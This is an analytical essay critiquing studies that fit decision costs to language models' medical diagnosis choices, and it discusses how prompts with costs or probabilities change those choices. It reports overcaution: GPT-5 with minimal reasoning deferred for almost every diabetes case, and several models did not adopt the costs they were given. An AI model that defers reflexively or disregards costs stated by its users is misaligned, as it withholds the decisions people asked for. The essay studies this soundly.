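For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted costs matched 98.6 per cent of the decisions about diabetes, and the stated costs matched none. This is probably because the model deferred for almost everyone, while deferring was never the best choice under its stated costs. If so, the fitted costs predict its decisions no better than a rule of always deferring. They also give almost no information about how the model weighs missed cases against false alarms, since any large enough *M* and *F* would make it always defer.

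This explanation has some indirect support. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the same language models on the same four illnesses, and asked whether a model's action helps to predict who is ill once its reported probability is known. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, knowing the action improved the prediction by 0.00 per cent, as one would expect from an action that hardly varied. The result could also occur if the reported probability already reflected all the information the model had.

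A fair test would compare the match rates with those of a simple rule that always predicts each language model's most common action for each illness. The published results don't include how often the models took each action, and those frequencies could considerably change how the match rates are interpreted. If GPT-5 with high reasoning took its most common action 40 per cent of the time, the fitted costs, with a match rate of 74.6 per cent, remove 58 per cent of the errors that the simple rule would make. If it took that action 70 per cent of the time, they remove only 15 per cent.

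### Telling a model which costs to use

Yamin and colleagues then added specific costs to the prompt and tried to predict how much the model's decisions would improve. They simulated decisions from the reported probabilities twice, first with the costs fitted at baseline and then with the costs in the prompt. They scored both sets of decisions against the patients' true diagnoses, using the prompt's costs, and calculated the percentage reduction in total loss.

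This prediction had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reduction across language models, illnesses and sets of costs. It used none of the decisions made after the prompt, so it could have failed completely. It tests together the assumptions that costs and probabilities describe the model's decisions and that the model adopts the costs it is given.

A correlation of 0.56 is respectable, though some of it may have been easy to achieve. A language model that nearly always defers can gain a lot by deferring less when the prompt gives deferral a large downside, so even a crude guess about its response would get some of the ordering right. A correlation also doesn't test whether the predicted reductions are the right size.

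For the second prediction, Yamin and colleagues re-estimated the costs from the decisions made after the prompt. They used the new costs to simulate the decisions and calculated the reduction in loss as before. The correlation between the predicted and actual reductions rose to 0.91.

| Added to the prompt | Correlation without re-estimating costs | Correlation with re-estimated costs |
|---|---|---|
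| New costs | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| True probabilities of illness | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The re-estimated costs come from the same decisions whose effect they are supposed to predict, so the higher figure doesn't show that they predict much better. An invented example shows how easily a high figure can arise this way. Suppose a language model sees 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and correctly reports a probability of 0.3 for each. It always defers at baseline. A researcher then tries two prompts with different costs.

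| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of a false alarm, missed case and deferral | 1, 5, 0.5 | 1, 5, 1 |
| Best action at those costs | Defer | Diagnose illness |
| What the model does | Diagnoses illness | Defers |
| Change in loss predicted without re-estimating | None | 30% fall |
| Change in loss predicted with re-estimated costs | 40% rise | None |
| Actual change in loss | 40% rise | None |

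In both cases the model does the opposite of what the prompt's costs imply, yet the re-estimated costs "predict" the change in loss exactly. The fit assigns almost no cost to false alarms if the model diagnoses illness in everyone, and almost no cost to deferral if it always defers. These costs reproduce the model's decisions, so they also reproduce the loss.

Real decisions are more varied, and three costs can't reproduce every pattern. For example, no positive costs would fit well if a language model diagnosed illness only in patients it had rated as probably healthy. The 0.91 is therefore some evidence that costs and reported probabilities can roughly summarise the models' decisions after the prompt. The re-estimated costs matched 73.7 to 77.4 per cent of those decisions, depending on the model.

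Yamin and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.56 to 0.91 as a sign that the first prediction was imperfect because the models, though they still behaved as if they were minimising a set of costs, often didn't use the set in the prompt. If the models' decisions had stopped following any costs at all, re-estimating the costs would have helped much less.

This is a reasonable use of a refitted model. In the invented example, the researcher would correctly conclude from the refitted costs that the model had not adopted the ones she gave it. But this diagnosis describes past decisions and doesn't let her forecast what the model will do when given a third set of costs.

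### Telling a model the true probabilities

The other intervention was meant to change only what the models believed. Yamin and colleagues put the true probability of illness in the prompt, and predicted the effect by combining this probability with the costs fitted at baseline. The prediction failed, with a correlation of −0.26. When they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

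They conclude that the prompt also changed the models' effective preferences, mainly by raising the penalty for deferral relative to that for diagnostic errors. Models that had been deferring became more decisive. The baseline penalties could not predict this, because when the penalty for deferral is near zero, deferring remains the best action for nearly any probability.

The failed prediction is good evidence that the prompt changed something besides the probability, but it is less clear that the prompt changed the AI models' preferences. Because the researchers had fixed the probabilities, they could adjust only the costs in the value model, so any other effect of the prompt would show up as a change in costs.

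The question itself could cause one such effect. The models were asked whether they *could* make a decision, not whether deferring was worthwhile. A model that has just received a probability has a better reason to answer yes, even if its dislike of deferring has not grown.

The prompts also differ slightly in their example of the answer format. The example answer in the baseline prompt is that the model can't decide, while in the prompts with a probability it is that the model can. Language models sometimes copy examples, so this might explain part of the change. The refitted costs would look the same whether the cause was the probability, the question or the example.

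Yamin and colleagues also gave each model its own earlier estimate of the probability, which should not have changed its beliefs much. The models again became more decisive, so the number in the prompt did not have to be more accurate than the model's own estimate to have this effect. But this prompt and the one with the true probability contained the same example, so we can't tell whether the number or the example was responsible.

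### Tests that refitting could fail

An obvious improvement would be to re-estimate the costs on half the patients after the prompt and predict the change in loss for the other half. To prevent leakage, all the repeated decisions about one patient would have to stay in the same half, as in the companion study on beliefs, which used cross-validation. The same decisions would then no longer be used for both fitting and testing. With so few parameters, though, the correlations might not fall much, and the contrary model in the invented example would pass perfectly because it treats every patient the same way. Passing the test would show that the refitted costs describe the model's response to one prompt, but not that anyone could have predicted that response in advance.

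To test a forecast of how a language model will respond to an intervention, a researcher has to hold out whole prompts. Suppose she examines all but one set of costs and finds that the model's cost ratios move about 60 per cent of the way from their baseline values to the ones in the prompt. She can then predict the ratios for the remaining set before looking at those decisions. The published results suggest that this would be difficult. GPT-5's ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings at high reasoning and 25 per cent at minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's did so even more often.

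For the other intervention, the researchers could use the costs fitted when each model received its own probability estimate to predict its decisions when it received the true probability. If a number in the prompt reliably raises the cost of deferral, these costs should predict those decisions much better than the baseline costs do. The researchers would also have to use the same example in every prompt to rule it out as the cause.

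Re-estimated values can also provide strong evidence if the researcher states in advance what they should be. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using 1,248 descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. They told newer language models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 0.1 to 100, and compared each ratio with the one they estimated from the model's decisions.

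GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the requested ratios closely over most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded. As in the earlier study, the researchers estimated these ratios from decisions made after the prompt. But here they could compare each estimate with the requested ratio, and several did not match.

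The same study includes behaviour that no cost ratio can explain. Other researchers had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, identified 48 per cent of emergencies while wrongly referring about 10 per cent of other patients. It reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, whose own probability estimates would have identified more emergencies at the same rate of wrong referrals. Changing the cost ratio only changes the probability threshold for a referral, so it can't explain the difference. The study's researchers suggest that the service may not have followed a single consistent utility function, though they could not reproduce its exact configuration.

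A researcher can also state the costs in the prompt instead of fitting them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, and ask for a probability and an action in the same answer. For example, if giving a student unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the model should intervene whenever it puts the probability of dropping out at 0.091 or more. If it reports 0.2 and does nothing, the researcher cannot adjust the costs to make the decision consistent with that probability.

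They also separately measure how far a model's probability shifts when costs appear in the prompt. This matters for the earlier study because its main analysis held the reported probabilities fixed. When the prompt included costs, Llama's probabilities typically differed from its original ones by 0.22, compared with 0.10 between repetitions of the original question. Its re-estimated costs may therefore partly reflect changes in belief, although Yamin and colleagues report broadly similar results when they used the shifted probabilities.
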